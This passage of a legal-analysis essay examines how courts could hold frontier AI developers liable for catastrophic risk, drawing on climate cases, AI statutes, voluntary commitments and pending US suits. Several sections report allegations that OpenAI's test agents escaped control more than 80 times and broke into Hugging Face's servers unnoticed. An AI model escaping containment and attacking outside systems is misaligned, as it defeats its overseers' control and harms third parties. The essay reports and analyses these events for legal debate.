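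| The right to sue | A Dutch law that lets organisations sue for residents | State attorneys general, some nonprofits | Nonprofits must show a loss of their own |
| A remedy | An order to reach a result by a date | An injunction, or an order to end a nuisance | A limit on capability is hard to define |

### What developers have already admitted

Claimants suing AI developers have no findings with the standing of the IPCC's. The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, cites the panel's brief on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But the panel is new, and governments have not spent years negotiating from its reports.

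Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026, relying instead on the defendants' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors, two days before the suit, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

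These admissions make it awkward for a defendant to deny the danger, but they are a poor substitute for an IPCC report. Amodei's 25% figure covers AI as a whole and doesn't show how much of the risk comes from Anthropic. Companies also tend to warn investors of every risk their lawyers can think of, because investors can sue over a risk the company left out.

OpenAI's incident record is more useful because it concerns past events, which a court can check without forecasting anything. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court would still have to decide what a break-in at one company implies about the danger to everyone else.

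### Negligence and the unwritten duty of care

American claimants can sue in negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools for dealing with harm from products such as self-driving cars. It is harder to prove whether a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseen interaction between systems caused a particular accident.

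In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a way round this problem. Under the malfunction doctrine in product liability, someone injured when a new car's brakes fail can ask a jury to infer a defect without identifying the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would bring a similar doctrine into negligence law for AI models that behave much as a human wrongdoer would, such as agents that break into another company's servers.

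The inference is sound only if careful developers rarely have such accidents, so a developer can try to rebut it by arguing that its rivals face the same problem. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the company's spokesman said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If all careful developers sometimes lose control of their agents, one escape is weak evidence that OpenAI was careless.

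An American court rejected a similar argument in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because, without working radios, they missed the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a new safety device. On that reasoning, OpenAI could not excuse a poorly isolated test environment by showing that its rivals' environments were no better. It could still argue that no one could have isolated it better.

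*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits cite a California law that also prevents developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under that law, developers can still dispute causation on ordinary grounds or argue that someone else, such as a rival developer, was at fault.

Under the Dutch unwritten duty of care, a claimant who can name a specific precaution does not have to prove a percentage. A judge could use the Cellar Hatch criteria to ask how likely an escape was, how much damage it could do, and what it would have cost to isolate the test environment properly and monitor it. EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage is likely to occur, so a Dutch court that accepted jurisdiction could apply this standard to an American company. The criteria would help less if the claimant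 wanted the developer to stop training more capable models, because it is unclear at what level of capability a careful company would stop.

### A state's duty to control dangerous activities

Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention bind states, so a claimant who relied on them would sue a government for failing to control developers. The leading case on dangerous activities is Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004). In 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Two years later it did, and the resulting landslide killed 39 people in the slum below, nine of them relatives of Mr Öneryıldız.

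The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 2. It held that states must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, with rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must make those involved take practical precautions. The authorities could have installed a gas-extraction system at the tip without excessive expense.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on this line of cases in Urgenda. It added that a government must take suitable measures when there is a sufficiently genuine possibility that the danger will materialise (5.6.2), so a government could not wait for certainty about an AI catastrophe before acting.

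Developing a model that could help someone make a pathogen fits the idea of a dangerous private activity fairly well. But the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, are not parties to the Convention. Britain is a party, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Other European governments could be sued for failing to protect their residents from models sold in their countries.

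An EU government could reply that the EU's AI Act already regulates developers. A claimant could answer that the act does not require a company to get a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, however powerful, although licensing was among the rules the Strasbourg court expected in Öneryıldız. But states have wide discretion over how they protect people, so a court would probably accept the act as adequate unless nobody enforced it.

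### Statutes that bind each developer

Legislators have begun to impose duties on individual developers, which saves a judge from having to derive a duty from general principles.

| Statute | Developers covered | Main duties | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | European Commission; fines up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
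| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

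None of them excuses a developer because its rivals are careless. California's law addresses a version of the substitution argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a public source, such as a textbook, but only if that source is not a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives similar information.

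But SB 53 largely requires a developer to follow the framework it has written. If that framework lets the developer relax a safeguard in response to competitors, doing so may comply with the law. The European duty to mitigate systemic risks does not depend on the company's own policy in the same way, and the Commission can ultimately require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

Public authorities hold most of the power to enforce these statutes. In the Netherlands, however, breaking a statute is itself unlawful under article 6:162 if the rule protects the interest at stake. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a Dutch organisation could argue that a developer that breaks it also wrongs the residents the organisation represents.

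### Voluntary promises as evidence

The Dutch court's 25% figure came from non-binding texts. The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. That promise had no exception for what competitors do, so it is hard to reconcile with the competitor clauses that several of these companies wrote later.

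A claimant could use the Seoul text as evidence that developers recognise a duty to stop. It would help a court much less in deciding when they must stop, because each company sets its own thresholds. The Dutch judges, by contrast, had a single numerical range that governments had endorsed for years.

A judge might look for the minimum common to all the developers' policies, as the Dutch court did when it identified a minimum fair share. But if four companies protect their model weights with strong security and a fifth with weak security, the common minimum is weak security. Any company could then lower the standard for all five by weakening its own policy, whereas no single country could have rewritten the conference decisions behind the Dutch court's range.

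The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not fix a level of risk either. Six companies, including the five that the nonprofits are suing, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue that outside checks are too burdensome. The day before the accord, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports. An auditor who can only report problems has less power than one whose approval a model needs, though both need similar access.

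Promises carry more weight in consumer law, because a company that misdescribes its own safety practices deceives people whatever its rivals do. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The court can judge OpenAI against its own promise, so it needs no consensus among developers. Companies can reduce this exposure by promising less, so the risk of liability might discourage them from publishing ambitious policies.

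### The suits now before American courts

Four groups of claimants have asked American courts to restrain AI developers:

| Claimant | Date in 2026 | Defendant | Main order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 28 September (motion) | OpenAI | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight other states | 14 October | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values |
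| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Five developers | No model more capable than each company's best current one |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI | Changes to its business practices, repayment of profits and civil penalties |

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI has so far replied mostly through spokespeople, and some of its replies mention competitors. In response to the eight states' lawsuit, it said that many other AI products lack its protections for young users, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

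OpenAI has not said that a rival would cause the harm if it did not. Asking for industry-wide rules is closer to Shell's plea that governments should act first. In the private suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues instead that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

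In its motion, Florida uses the developers' calls for regulation against them. It says the defendants claim they cannot stop unless the government forces them to, and it presents the injunction as the help they asked for. This is a good reply to a company that says competition prevents it from slowing down. But OpenAI wanted a rule that also bound its competitors, and an order against OpenAI alone would not do that.

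The nonprofits' suit comes closer, because it would bind all five companies. Urgenda could not bring every state before a Dutch court, but a San Francisco court could restrain most of the leading American developers at once. None of the five could then build a stronger model that another had given up. The complaint objects to the remaining argument, that someone else will build such models anyway, on the ground that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable.

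That objection supports a duty, but it doesn't stop developers outside the case from catching up. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, a freeze longer than that could give China the lead, unless the American order persuaded Chinese developers to slow down too.

Like a ban on new oil fields, the order would spare the judge from dividing a budget. But a more capable model is harder to identify than a barrel of oil. If a new model were better at programming and worse at biology, the court would have to decide which tests counted.

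### Objections about standing, competence and speculation

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf, but a private claimant under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the spending is not for the lawsuit. The nonprofits may therefore have standing without showing that any AI model has harmed their members.

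A harder question is whether judges should make such decisions at all. California courts can refuse an injunction under this law if granting one would involve them in complex economic policy. The defendants can also point out that legislators have considered frontier AI and chosen milder rules than a freeze. SB 53 mainly requires transparency, and in 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The German carmakers won on a similar argument.

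A federal statute could end some of these cases. In American Electric Power v Connecticut (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common-law claims against five large power companies over their emissions. The current AI suits rely on state law, so Congress would have to override that law to end them, much as New Zealand's parliament did with climate claims in tort.

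Defendants will also say that the harm is speculative. The probabilities would matter a great deal under a test like the one in Lliuya's case, where the court in Hamm found a risk of about 1% over 30 years too low. If a developer creates a 2% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, each person's risk over 30 years is about 45%. If the yearly risk is 0.002%, the 30-year risk is 0.06%, far below Lliuya's.

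If the catastrophe would kill only one person in a thousand, each person's risk is about 0.05% even at the higher figure. A court that considered only the danger to each claimant could therefore reject every claim over the risk of a catastrophe that would kill eight million people. Public nuisance law fits this danger better because it concerns harm to a community, and courts applying human-rights law can also consider a threat to a whole population.

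This objection is weaker against a claim about incidents that have already happened. According to IBTimes UK, California claims that OpenAI's unsafe tests could do more damage to other companies, public bodies and people online than they are worth to society. A judge can assess that claim without predicting whether AI will cause human extinction.

### Why damages may come too late

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. A safeguard that halves this risk prevents $5 billion of expected damage a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by only $0.5 billion a year. If the safeguard costs $2 billion a year, a company that cares only about its own losses will not buy it.

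Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also works on climate law, has made this problem central to the debate. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages in cases where compensation is still possible. In the example, the uncollectable part of the loss is $9 trillion, or $9 billion a year in expectation. If the same carelessness also causes a smaller accident once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $90 billion per accident would cover that expected loss. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save the company the full $5 billion a year.

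Each developer would pay for the danger in its own conduct, so it would gain nothing by showing that its rivals were dangerous too. However, a jury would have to quantify a catastrophe that had not happened. The award could be hundreds of times the actual damage, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

Weil also wants strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. By February 2026 his framework included compulsory insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

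Other scholars give tort law a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think it should mainly fill gaps until regulators act, though Weil (2024) disputes this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that tort law suits many ordinary AI harms, but objects to letting judges and juries set the standard of care for frontier development. In an economic model by Chen et al., rules that limit extreme risk can do better than liability.

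Developers' secrecy is an obstacle to both approaches. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that this secrecy makes safety claims hard to verify and liability hard to establish, and they propose standard safety documentation. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* explains the existing law to developers and policymakers. For a later RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts because it remained uncertain which legal measures would reduce the risk.

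None of this scholarship appears to apply the climate judgments on partial responsibility to AI developers, although Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, introduces Weil as mainly a climate law scholar. Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and health care. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a precedent.

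American nuclear law makes reactor owners share some of the cost of an accident. If an accident costs more than the $500 million of insurance that each large plant must carry, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of which one failed. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safeguards. But the nuclear pool comes to roughly $15 billion, a small fraction of the losses that frontier developers have warned about, so a pool of that size would not remove the need for court orders to prevent a catastrophe.
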